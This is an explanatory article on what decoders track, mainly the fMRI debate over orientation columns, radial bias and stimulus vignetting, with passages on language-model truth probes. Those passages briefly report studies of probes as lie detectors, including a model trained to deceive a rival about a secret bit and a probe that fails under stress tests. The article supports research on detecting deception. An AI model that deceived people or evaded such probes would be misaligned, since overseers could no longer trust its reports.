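# Confounded decoders: what brain decoders and language-model truth probes actually track

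## What does a decoder measure, and how can it succeed by reading the wrong variable?

A decoder is a classifier that predicts a variable from the recorded activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists train decoders on brain scans to tell whether a person was looking at a face or a house, or which way a striped pattern they saw was tilted. AI researchers train them on the internal activity of language models to tell whether a statement is true or whether a model's answer is a lie. They usually call a decoder a probe, and a probe that separates true statements from false ones is a truth probe.

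A decoder's target variable is the variable its makers want it to predict. Good predictions show that something in the activity varies with the target, but not that it is the target. Much of the dispute over decoders is about this difference.

### From a brain scan to a decision boundary

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they use. Blood with oxygen differs magnetically from blood without it, so a scanner can detect the surplus. The signal is slow and coarse. It peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after the activity, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the response to a small stimulus spreads over about 3.5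 mm of tissue, according to an estimate cited in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022). The scan divides the brain into voxels, blocks usually 1 to 3 mm on a side, with one measurement for each.

Suppose a volunteer views a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) on each of many trials, tilted left on some and right on others. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) introduces the method with a very similar experiment. If the researcher records from 200 voxels in V1, each trial yields 200 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a 200-dimensional space. A linear decoder multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It outputs "left" if the sum is above the threshold and "right" if it is below. The points where the sum equals the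 threshold form the decision boundary. With two voxels this boundary is a straight line, with three it is a flat plane, and with 200 it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, called a hyperplane. Training finds the weights and threshold that best separate the left trials from the right ones. The decoder can be reliable even if no single voxel responds much more to one tilt than to the other, because it can combine small differences across many voxels.

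With many voxels and few trials, a boundary of this kind will separate almost anything, including labels that someone assigned by flipping a coin. So researchers score the decoder on trials that they kept out of its training. In cross-validation they split the data into parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the one left over, and repeat until every fold has had its turn as the test. The average share of correct answers is the decoder's accuracy. Chance is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% when two classes are equally common. (It moves when they aren't. If 70% of the statements in a test set are true, a decoder whose output is always "true" scores 70%.)

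### The same procedure on a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list. This running total is the residual stream. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements, picks one layer and one token, often the last of the statement, and copies that token's list at that layer. The probe is trained to predict the labels from these numbers, as a brain decoder is from voxels. The researcher can read the model's activity directly instead of inferring it from noisy scans of blood flow, but the problem of interpretation is the same.

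The usual classifier is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum, just as above, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · r + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the residual-stream vector, w is the vector of weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a probe of this form predicts whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The approach goes back to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell used it in 2023 to classify statements as true or false, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

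Overfitting is a greater risk here than with voxels because the lists are so long. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers for each, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even if the numbers had no real relationship to the labels. The study used five-fold cross-validation and chose the probe's settings in a second round nested inside the first. It then reran the whole procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer to measure how well the probe scores by chance.

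A probe outputs a score, and its accuracy depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have an AUROC of 1 on new data and an accuracy of 50% if all the scores have drifted to one side of the old threshold.

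### Why held-out data do not expose a confound

Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to predict from brain scans whether a person is male or female, in order to learn how the sexes differ in the anatomy of particular regions. The decoder does well, but it could do so using overall size alone, because men have on average about 15% more volume inside the skull. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, use this case to define a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest, that correlates with the target, and that the data encode. A variable that correlates with sex but leaves no trace in the scan can't help the decoder, and brain size isn't a confound for someone studying brain size. A confound is a problem when the researcher wants to know what information the decoder used, but not when the only goal is correct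 predictions.

Cross-validation catches a decoder that has fit chance patterns in its training cases, because those patterns won't hold in new cases. But a confound runs through the whole dataset, so a random split puts the same correlation into both halves, and a decoder that relies on it still passes. The shuffled-label test misses confounds too. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as their link to the target, so a decoder that reads only the confound will score well above the shuffled runs.

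As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have contained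 the same tokens.

### A worked example: 90, 50 and 10 percent

Suppose a truth probe is trained on 1,000 statements, half of them true. The true statements tend to be long and the false ones short, so truth and length agree (long and true, or short and false) in 900 cases. If the probe reads only length and labels every long statement "true" and every short one "false", it is right exactly when truth and length agree, so its accuracy on any test set is the share of statements for which they do.

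Compare it with a second probe, which really does read truth but reads it imperfectly, and errs on 10% of statements whatever their length.

| Test set of 1,000 statements | Truth and length agree in | Probe that reads only length | Probe that reads truth with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Truth and length unrelated | 500 | 50% | 90% |
| Relation reversed | 100 | 10% | 90% |

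On data like the training data, no score can separate the two probes. The other rows can. Training a decoder under one condition and testing it under another, where target and confound stand in a different relation, is a transfer test. (With equally many true and false statements, and the same rate of agreement in both groups, the AUROCs of the length-reading probe are likewise 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.)

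Real decoders often read a mixture of variables, so intermediate scores are easy to misread. Suppose a probe follows length on 60% of statements and truth on the other 40%, and this split is independent of whether the two agree. It scores 94% on the first test set, 70% on the second and 46% on the third. Someone who ran only the reversed test might conclude from the near-chance score that the probe had found nothing, when it actually reads both variables, which usually give opposite answers on that test.

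An image-recognition experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) comes close to a pure case of reading the wrong variable. The experimenters gave handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the digit's shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They also coloured the images red or green, so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test set. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set; a rule that used colour alone would have scored 85% and 10%. The same kind of network scored 73.5% and 73.0% on grey versions of the images. Anyone choosing between the two networks by training accuracy would have picked the one that relied mostly on colour. A later replication in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*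 (2021) found that the ordinary network also does well on test images if colour matches the labels as often as it did in training, so testing on new images of that kind would not have changed the choice.

### What a score below chance can show

A decoder with no information about the target scores about 50%. One that is wrong 90% of the time must be picking up something closely related to the target, since reversing its answers would make it right 90% of the time. Similarly, reversing a decoder's scores changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. A result far below chance on a transfer test is therefore stronger evidence about what a decoder reads than a result at chance. A decoder that scores 50% may depend on the confound, or it may just fail on the new material. But if the suspected confound agrees with the target in 10% of test cases, a decoder that reads the confound should score about 10%, and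 a score of 10% confirms that prediction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a truth probe that reached an AUROC of 0.899 at separating a model's correct answers from false ones it gave while playing a character. The same probe scored 0.105 on another test, where the correct answer always broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it.

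A collapse like this doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth, as Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In his experiment, a model should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the two labels agree 100% of the time, compared with 90% in the example above. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that the training data give no basis for saying which label the probe has learned. On one deceptive model, a probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials had an average AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice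 as many training examples, including labelled rival trials.

A decoder can score below chance even when no confound has changed sides between two datasets. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which cross-validation itself produces 0% accuracy. An experiment has four runs, each containing conditions A and B once. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. The measurement depends only on order, with a value of 10 for the first condition and 20 for the second. This balanced design makes the averages of A and B identical across all four runs. When run 1 is held out, however, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining runs, so the decoder learns that A is larger. In run 1 A is smaller, so the decoder gets both conditions wrong. The same happens when any other run is held out. A researcher who finds a score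 below chance in ordinary cross-validation should suspect the design before drawing any conclusion about the brain.

### Decodable, read, used

A held-out score above chance shows that the target can be predicted from the activity. Transfer tests help identify which variable the decoder reads, but they only check for confounds that researchers chose to vary, so a decoder that passes may still depend on another confound. Neither kind of test shows whether the brain or the network itself uses the information. That requires causal evidence that changing the information would change later processing or behaviour.

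*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for keeping such questions apart. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals further, so a linear decoder's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. An internal state can also hold relevant information in an easily decodable form without affecting what the system does. This may also happen in language models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), probes identified a model's hidden concept almost perfectly in some settings where the model's output layer did not rank the concept's word highly.

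Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the brain represents it. Their main example is decoding the orientation of gratings from V1. Neuroscientists know fairly well how neurons there encode orientation, and decoders predict it from fMRI with high accuracy, yet Ritchie and colleagues list three competing explanations of what those decoders were reading.

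## Do fMRI decoders of orientation read fine columns or a coarse map?

In V1, neurons that prefer edges of the same orientation are grouped in columns that run through the depth of the cortex. The preferred orientation changes gradually from one column to the next, and the full range repeats about every 2 mm in humans (about every 1 mm in monkeys). A column is 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide, according to Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*. An ordinary fMRI voxel is much too large to isolate one column. Gardner and Merriam (2021), in *Population Models, Not Analyses, of Human Neuroscience Measurements*, estimate that a voxel 2.5 mm on a side holds roughly 750,000 neurons in about 25 columns. Such a voxel contains neurons for every orientation, so it should respond about equally to all orientations.

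Yet in 2005 Kamitani and Tong, and separately Haynes and Rees, decoded the orientation of gratings from human V1 at ordinary resolution. Everyone in the dispute accepts this result, which other laboratories have since repeated, but they disagree about what in V1 the decoders were picking up. The exciting conclusion was that the decoders were reading the columns, but V1 also has a much larger pattern that changes with a grating's orientation.

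### Uneven columns or a radial bias

Columns are irregular in shape and size and don't line up with the scanner's grid, so a voxel will usually contain slightly more of some orientations than of others. Suppose 13 of a voxel's 25 columns prefer left tilt and 12 prefer right, and each column responds with 2 units to its preferred tilt and 1 unit to the other. A left-tilted grating then produces 13 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 38 units, and a right-tilted one produces 12 × 2 + 13 × 1 = 37. The difference is less than 3%, which is easily lost in the noise of one voxel, but a decoder can combine the small biases of hundreds of voxels.

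Researchers call this account hyperacuity, or superresolution, because it implies that a decoder can recover detail finer than the voxels. The account was appealing because, if the method worked for orientation in V1, it might work for anything the brain organises in columns, without a finer scanner.

The rival account relies on V1's map of the visual field, known as a retinotopic map. Each voxel responds to one region of the field, and its angular position is the direction of that region from the centre of gaze. Radial bias is a stronger response to orientations that point towards the centre of gaze. A voxel whose region is at 12 o'clock responds a little more to vertical stripes, and one whose region is at 3 o'clock to horizontal stripes. *The radial bias* (2006) confirmed the effect with tests of human vision and with fMRI in people and monkeys.

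This bias is enough to reveal a grating's tilt. Stripes that lean left point roughly towards the centre of gaze in the upper left and lower right quarters of the visual field, so the parts of V1 that represent those quarters respond slightly more. For stripes that lean right, the response is stronger in the parts that represent the other two quarters. A decoder could distinguish the two tilts from four averages, each taken over a large piece of V1, with no information about columns.

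### Two maps from the same three people

In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) measured the coarse pattern directly and then tested how much of the decoding depended on it. The three participants in the main experiment were all co-authors. They viewed a large grating in a ring between 4.5° and 9.5° from the centre of gaze. A demanding memory task with digits at the centre kept their eyes still and their attention off the grating. The grating stepped through 16 orientations, 1.5 seconds each, in a repeating 24-second cycle.

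The researchers used phase-encoded mapping. A voxel that prefers 45° peaks once in every 24-second cycle, a few seconds after the grating passes 45°, because the blood takes time to respond. They fitted a sine wave with a 24-second period to each voxel's signal and read the preferred orientation from the wave's phase (the timing of its peak). To cancel the delay, they turned the grating clockwise in half the runs and anticlockwise in the other half, reversed the anticlockwise signals in time, and averaged the two sets.

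They then mapped angular position in the same way, replacing the grating with a pair of flickering checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre. The wedges rotated through the same ring, again in 16 steps over 180°. This gave each voxel a preferred angular position as well as a preferred orientation, and the two should be equal under a pure radial bias.

The maps were clearly related. The circular correlation, a correlation for angles, was 0.52 across the three people and 0.53, 0.40 and 0.65 in each individually. It reached 0.78 among the half of the voxels with the cleaner signals. This correlation ignores any constant offset between the maps, so the researchers measured the offset separately and found that it was no more than 9° in any one person.

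A few obvious artefacts did not explain the match. Gaze position, recorded in one session, showed no relation to the grating's orientation. The map remained when Freeman and colleagues blurred the ring's edges over 5°, though the correlation dropped to 0.36. It also appeared with finer stripes like those Kamitani and Tong used, with a correlation of 0.28 in two people. But they found no clear radial map near the centre of gaze, and could not tell whether it was absent there or just hard to measure.

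### Can a decoder manage with the map alone, and can it manage without it?

With 16 orientations, chance is 6.25%. A linear decoder trained on half of the runs and tested on the other half was right 54% of the time. The researchers ran two further tests to find out where this accuracy came from.

In the first, the researchers sorted voxels into bins by angular position and averaged the signals in each bin before decoding. If column biases carry the information, such averaging should ruin it. Two voxels that respond to the same part of the visual field have no reason to contain the same surplus of columns, so their biases would tend to cancel. Radial biases wouldn't cancel, because voxels in the same bin share them. For comparison, the researchers also averaged randomly chosen voxels in groups. As the groups grew larger, random averaging drove accuracy down to chance, but averaging by angular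 position left it well above chance even with very few bins. The coarse map was therefore sufficient for decoding. (Of course, a decoder with access to all the separate voxels might still use columns as well.)

The second test removed the map and left everything else. For each voxel, let y be its signal during the orientation experiment, and let x be a 24-second sine wave that peaks at the time predicted by that voxel's angular position. The researchers subtracted from y the part that lies along x:

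r = y − ((y · x) / (x · x)) x

What remains, r, has no component that rises and falls in step with x. Decoding from r was right 20% of the time.

Removing any wave would cause some of that drop. As a control, the researchers shuffled the angular positions among the voxels and removed waves with the wrong timing, and accuracy was still 43%. This is roughly the accuracy to expect if hyperacuity is correct. If a voxel's preferred orientation came from its accidental mix of columns, it would be unrelated to the voxel's angular position. Removing the right wave should then lower accuracy about as much as removing a random one, but it lowered accuracy far more.

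But 20% is still about three times chance, which Freeman and colleagues attributed to imperfect removal. They had measured the two maps on different days, with noise in both, and a small timing error leaves a substantial part of the signal. If a voxel's response is a pure wave and the removed wave is out of phase by an angle δ, a fraction sin δ of the response's amplitude remains. Since 180° of orientation fills a full 360° cycle, an error of 10° in the preferred orientation is a phase error of 20°, which leaves 34% of the amplitude. The leftover signal is the same in every run, so a decoder can learn it.

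To estimate how much accuracy such errors could account for, they repeated the procedure with wedge position, which can be decoded without columns. Any accuracy left after the map was removed would therefore have to come from imperfect removal. Two of the participants repeated the angular-position experiment. The researchers added noise to the second dataset until wedge position was as hard to decode as orientation had been, then removed the map measured in the first session. The 20% for orientation fell within the range of accuracies that remained, and they concluded that the coarse map was necessary for decoding as well as sufficient. Gardner and Merriam later wrote that removing the radial component makes decoding "impossible". That is too strong, because some accuracy remained, and attributing it to imperfect removal depends entirely on the comparison with wedges.

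The coarse map also explains why decoders trained on one day work on another. A person never lies in exactly the same position in the scanner twice, so each voxel samples a somewhat different set of columns each time, but the shift hardly affects how voxels sample a map several centimetres across. When one participant repeated the orientation experiment, the preferred orientations from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.69.

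Some early findings hold whether decoders read fine columns or a coarse map. Kamitani and Tong trained a decoder on single gratings, and it could then predict which of two overlaid gratings a person was attending to. Freeman and colleagues point out that, either way, this is evidence that attention changes activity in V1.

### Why blurring the data could not settle it

Before these tests, researchers had tried to find the scale of the signal by filtering it. Low-pass filtering blurs the image, removing fine detail and keeping broad trends. High-pass filtering does the opposite. Swisher and colleagues (2010) reported that decoding got worse after low-pass filtering and still worked after high-pass filtering, and they took both results as evidence for columns.

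Freeman and colleagues also found that orientation decoding got worse with blurring and survived high-pass filtering. They then applied the same filters to the wedge data, and the decoding of angular position behaved almost identically, although V1 maps angular position smoothly, on a scale of centimetres. If filtering gives the same result for a variable that columns can't encode, it can't be used to detect a contribution from columns.

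The reason is that a large map also contains fine detail. Preferred angular position rises steadily across V1 and then reverses at the border with the next visual area, forming roughly a triangle wave. A triangle wave is a slow sine wave plus weaker, faster ones, and the faster ones pass through a high-pass filter. The folds of the cortex add more fine detail.

Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, describe another way a coarse bias can produce fine-scale differences. Some voxels contain mostly grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies are, while their neighbours may contain mostly white matter. Suppose the same coarse bias produces a difference in response between two orientations of 1.0 in a mostly grey voxel and 0.2 in the mostly white voxel beside it. A high-pass filter will preserve this sharp change, although the neurons in both voxels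 have the same preference. Some of the team's own evidence for fine-scale signals in 2013 had relied on filtering.

### A flaw in the yardstick

Pratte, Sy and colleagues (2016), in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding*, repeated the removal test and got the same result. After they removed the coarse map, accuracy was 26%, no higher than the limit set by the wedge comparison. They then argued that the comparison was unfair.

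A wedge has sharp edges, so it enters and leaves the region a voxel responds to abruptly, producing a narrow bump in the signal. A narrow bump repeated every 24 seconds is the sum of a 24-second wave and its harmonics, which are waves at two, three and four times its frequency. The removal procedure took out only the 24-second wave, so a decoder could still find the wedge from the harmonics. The response to a rotating grating was close to a pure sine wave, so the same procedure left little of it behind. The wedge data therefore kept more accuracy after removal than a radial bias in the orientation data would have, which made it too high a benchmark.

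When Pratte and colleagues also removed the second and third harmonics from the wedge data, the benchmark fell, and the remaining accuracy for orientation was now significantly above it. They got the same result when they ran the experiment with a wedge that faded in and out smoothly and removed only the 24-second wave, as in the original analysis.

They also objected that the stimulus changed too quickly. Blood responds slowly, so at 1.5 seconds per orientation the responses to neighbouring orientations overlap. This blurring leaves a voxel with a single preferred orientation almost unchanged, but it makes a voxel with two or three peaks, as an irregular mix of columns might produce, look as though it had one. The fast design would therefore hide the signals that hyperacuity predicts. With a cycle of 72 seconds instead of 24, and the original sharp wedge, orientation decoding again exceeded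 the comparison.

In a final experiment, they showed single orientations in 16-second blocks and plotted each voxel's response to every orientation. A radial bias predicts a curve with one peak, but about two thirds of V1 voxels were better described by curves that allowed two or three peaks.

This is good evidence that the radial bias isn't the only source of orientation information, which is all the title claims. It is weaker evidence for columns, because a voxel could also have two peaks if two coarse biases act on it, say one towards radial orientations and one towards vertical. Pratte and colleagues reply that the known vertical bias is strongest near the centre of gaze, while voxels with several peaks appeared throughout V1. That counts against this pair of biases, but it doesn't show that the source is columns.

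### Spirals

A different objection, which goes back to *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns* (2009), uses stimuli meant to remove the radial bias. A logarithmic spiral crosses every line from the centre at the same angle. If one spiral is tilted 45° clockwise from the radial direction and another 45° anticlockwise, the two are perpendicular to each other at every point but equally far from radial. A voxel that prefers only radial orientations should respond equally to both, so a decoder that depends on radial bias should perform at chance.

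Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, tested 18 people with 2 mm voxels. Decoding from V1 was 77% accurate for two gratings and 69% accurate for two spirals, where chance was 50%. The lower accuracy for spirals is consistent with some contribution from radial bias, but spirals could still be decoded above chance.

They also made patchwork versions by cutting each picture into 36 tiles and swapping half of the tiles between the two members of a pair. Both pictures became similar-looking jumbles, but their stripes were still perpendicular to each other in every tile. Accuracy was 64% for the patchwork gratings and 62% for the patchwork spirals. The decoder therefore didn't need a difference in the overall shape of the picture, which higher visual areas might have detected and fed back to V1.

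The data of Alink and colleagues show a flaw in the spiral argument. The two spirals match only with respect to the radial direction. In the middle of the upper right quarter of the visual field, the radial direction is tilted by 45°, so one spiral's lines are vertical there and the other's are horizontal. In the upper left quarter, the reverse is true. If V1 has even a slight preference for vertical, the two spirals will produce opposite patterns across the quarters, just as two gratings do under a radial bias. Alink and colleagues found such a preference, which changed the response by about 0.02% of the signal in each direction, against an overall response of more than 2%. The radial bias for gratings was about as small.

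In 2013 the group behind the original mapping experiment followed this up. They found a preference for near-vertical orientations close to the centre of gaze, where the radial map had been hard to see. From each voxel's responses to gratings and its location in the visual field, they predicted which spiral it should prefer. The predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the measured preferences in three people. The estimated ceiling, given the noise, was about 0.65. As Gardner and Merriam put the case, the decoding of spirals requires a coarse map that isn't perfectly radial, and V1 appears to have one. (Merriam took part in both of these experiments, so the review is hardly a neutral party.)

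The result from the patchwork pictures is harder to dismiss. These pictures produced coarse radial and vertical modulations about ten times weaker than those from the whole gratings and spirals, yet decoding still worked. If the modulations came only from a fixed local preference, they should have followed the tiles and stayed as strong as before, so the coarse maps may depend partly on how the visual system treats large coherent patterns. Whatever weakened them, something other than those two maps probably helped the decoder.

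### Moving the voxels, and looking for voxels that disagree

The same 2013 follow-up included a direct test of whether decoders rely on columns. On alternate runs, the researchers moved the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half the width of a voxel. Since orientation preferences recur about every 2 mm, this changes which columns fall inside each voxel. They then trained a decoder on runs with one slice position and tested it on runs with the same position and on runs with the other. Hyperacuity predicts a loss of accuracy when the positions differ, but the researchers found no loss for either gratings or spirals.

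Gardner and Merriam consider this perhaps the most compelling argument against superresolution. But only two people took part, and the test may not be very sensitive. The blood response spreads over more than a voxel's width, so voxel positions 1 mm apart share much of their signal. Even a decoder that depended on columns might lose only a little accuracy after such a small shift.

Alink and colleagues (2017) reported the opposite result. When they shifted their test images by 1 mm relative to the training images, accuracy fell significantly for four of the six sets of voxels they examined. However, they shifted the images by computer after the scan, which requires interpolating between voxels. Interpolation blurs the shifted images but not the originals, so the blurring may account for part of the loss.

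Their main experiment is more persuasive. They reanalysed the 2013 data on gratings and spirals within small patches of V1, each representing the middle of one quarter of the visual field. In such a patch, one grating is close to radial and the other is close to tangential (at right angles to radial). If only a coarse radial bias produced the voxels' preferences, every voxel in the patch should prefer the radial grating. Some voxels would prefer it more strongly because they contain more grey matter, but a difference in sensitivity can only change the size of a preference, not reverse it.

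Noise can make a voxel appear to have a preference, so the researchers sorted the voxels by preference on the training data and then checked whether each group supported decoding on separate test data. They did the same for the spirals, using vertical and horizontal preferences.

| Stimuli | All voxels in the patches | Only voxels with the expected coarse preference | Only voxels with the opposite preference |
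|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 74% | 75% (radial) | 63% (tangential) |
| Spirals | 68% | 68% (vertical) | 56% (horizontal) |

The voxels that go against the coarse map also carry information, although less of it. They are common, since 43.9% of voxels preferred the tangential grating and 56.1% preferred the radial one. The difference from the strong radial map of 2011 may have to do with the design. Alink and colleagues had 18 participants with less data from each, and used blocks instead of the fast rotating stimulus that Pratte and colleagues had criticised.

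So the coarse maps of radial and vertical preference don't account for everything. The source of the tangential voxels is less certain. An uneven mix of columns would produce them, but the result shows only that preferences vary over millimetres within a patch. Blood vessels that drain neighbouring tissue could also shape a pattern of that size, and contrast edges in a picture can create orientation preferences too.

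### Scanning at 0.6 mm

Later work with stronger magnets has supported the coarse map. Roth and colleagues used scans at 7 tesla (most of the experiments above used 3) from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. They still found a mostly radial map in V1 when they used a model that accounted for the effect of edges. Preferred orientation changed smoothly from voxel to voxel, which random samples of columns would not produce.

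Olman (2025), in a conference poster titled *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI*, tested whether fMRI can pick up columns by using voxels smaller than a column, at a resolution of 0.6 mm. Sixteen people viewed gratings at eight orientations in the scanner, and 13 of them gave high-quality data. About 76% of the voxels in the chosen regions of V1 responded clearly to the gratings. But a voxel's preferred orientation in the first half of a session did not reliably match its preferred orientation in the second half, and voxels were on average no more selective for orientation than expected by chance. The same data did show a radial bias.

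The poster's title is broader than its result. Pratte and colleagues note that other high-resolution studies have reported orientation columns in humans, so the failure to find them here may be specific to this type of scan or this amount of data. Olman also tested voxels one at a time, and a decoder can succeed by combining many voxels whose individual preferences are too noisy to replicate. Still, if columns are this hard to find with voxels smaller than a column, they probably contribute little to the signal in a 2 or 3 mm voxel, and an experimenter who decodes orientation at that resolution has little reason to attribute the result to columns.

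## Can the edge of a picture produce a false orientation signal?

In 2014 Thomas Carlson simulated a visual cortex in which each voxel drew equally on filters for every orientation, so no voxel had a preference of its own. The voxels still responded differently to different gratings. When the input was a grating inside a ring, the response was larger wherever the stripes met the ring's edge at a right angle. The simulation is a counterexample to an assumption made by both sides in the dispute over columns and maps, that a voxel responds more to some orientations only if at least some of its neurons favour them.

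The edges of such a ring run around the centre of gaze, so stripes that point towards the centre meet them at right angles. An effect of the edge would therefore look just like a radial bias. Such an effect could have produced the coarse map that Freeman and colleagues measured in 2011, because their ring was only 5° wide and no part of it was far from an edge.

### How an aperture adds components to a grating

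Fourier analysis describes any picture as a sum of gratings, each with its own orientation, contrast and spatial frequency (the number of light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field). The energy of each component grating is proportional to the square of its contrast. An endless grating has only one component, itself, but a grating inside an aperture also has others, which cancel the stripes outside the aperture.

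The arithmetic is easiest if the contrast fades in and out smoothly. Take vertical stripes with a spatial frequency of f, and let their contrast rise and fall g times per degree. If the contrast changes across the stripes, in the horizontal direction x, the picture is:

½(1 + cos 2πgx) · cos 2πfx = ½ cos 2πfx + ¼ cos 2π(f + g)x + ¼ cos 2π(f − g)x

The two new gratings are still vertical, but one has finer stripes and the other coarser ones. If the contrast changes along the stripes instead, in the vertical direction y, the picture is:

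½(1 + cos 2πgy) · cos 2πfx = ½ cos 2πfx + ¼ cos 2π(fx + gy) + ¼ cos 2π(fx − gy)

Now the new gratings tilt to either side of vertical, and their frequency is √(f² + g²), which is close to f when g is small. If f = 1 and g = 0.3, the new gratings in the first picture have frequencies of 0.7 and 1.3. In the second picture, both have a frequency of 1.04 and tilt about 17° from vertical.

Suppose a voxel sums over all orientations but responds only to frequencies between 0.84 and 1.19, a band half an octave wide. The tilted gratings at 1.04 add to its response, but the vertical ones at 0.7 and 1.3 fall outside the band. The voxel gets an energy of ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 from the second picture and only ¼ from the first, so its average response is 50% larger when the contrast changes along the stripes. Real neurons don't cut off so sharply, so the difference would be smaller. Someone who kept the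 aperture fixed and rotated the stripes would conclude that the voxel was tuned to orientation.

At the edge of a ring, contrast changes along the radius. Radial stripes run in the same direction, so they produce the larger response. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, call the effect stimulus vignetting, after the vignette, or frame, around the pattern. They prefer this to Carlson's term, "edge effect", because any change in contrast, sharp or gradual, produces it.

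Clifford and Mannion objected in 2015 that Carlson's result might be an artefact of the simulation. For example, if a bank of filters covers the orientations unevenly, its summed output can be larger for some gratings for reasons unrelated to the aperture. Roth, Heeger and Merriam therefore used a model whose filters cover position, orientation and spatial frequency evenly, so that the squares of the tuning curves add up to exactly one at every orientation and frequency. They gave it the gratings from the 2011 experiment and summed its output over all orientations. They still got a radial map, so uneven filters can't be the explanation.

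### Rings and wedges

A simulation shows only that an aperture could have this effect. To test it in people, Roth, Heeger and Merriam kept the gratings the same and changed the aperture by multiplying each grating by a second pattern, called a modulator. This broke the grating up into either concentric rings (a radial modulator) or wedges (an angular modulator). Vignetting predicts that voxels will prefer radial stripes with the rings, whose edges run around the centre, and that the same voxels will prefer tangential stripes with the wedges, whose edges run towards it. A preference built into the neurons should be the same with both modulators.

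Thirteen people took part. Five were scanned at 3 tesla with voxels of 2 × 2 × 2.5 mm, and eight at 7 tesla with voxels 1.2 or 0.9 mm on a side. The grating cycled through its orientations as in the 2011 study. The modulator didn't change during a run, so any signal that followed the 24-second cycle had to come from the grating's orientation or from its interaction with the modulator.

The maps turned as predicted. Voxels preferred radial stripes with rings and tangential stripes with wedges, on both scanners.

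Decoding results supported the same conclusion. A decoder trained and tested with the same modulator did well, but one trained with rings and tested with wedges, or the reverse, scored below chance. Chance was only 6.25%, so accuracy couldn't fall far below it. For a more informative test, the researchers shifted the orientation labels for the wedge data by 90°, so that a vertical grating counted as horizontal, and repeated the transfer test. Accuracy rose significantly above chance and came close to the level for a single modulator. This means that before the shift, the decoder had tended to mistake each grating for the one at right angles to it.

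A small gap remained (p = 0.046). It may have arisen because both patterns had the same circular inner and outer borders, whose effect would not turn with the modulator. But a little information from real orientation preferences would leave the same gap, and Roth, Heeger and Merriam could not rule that out.

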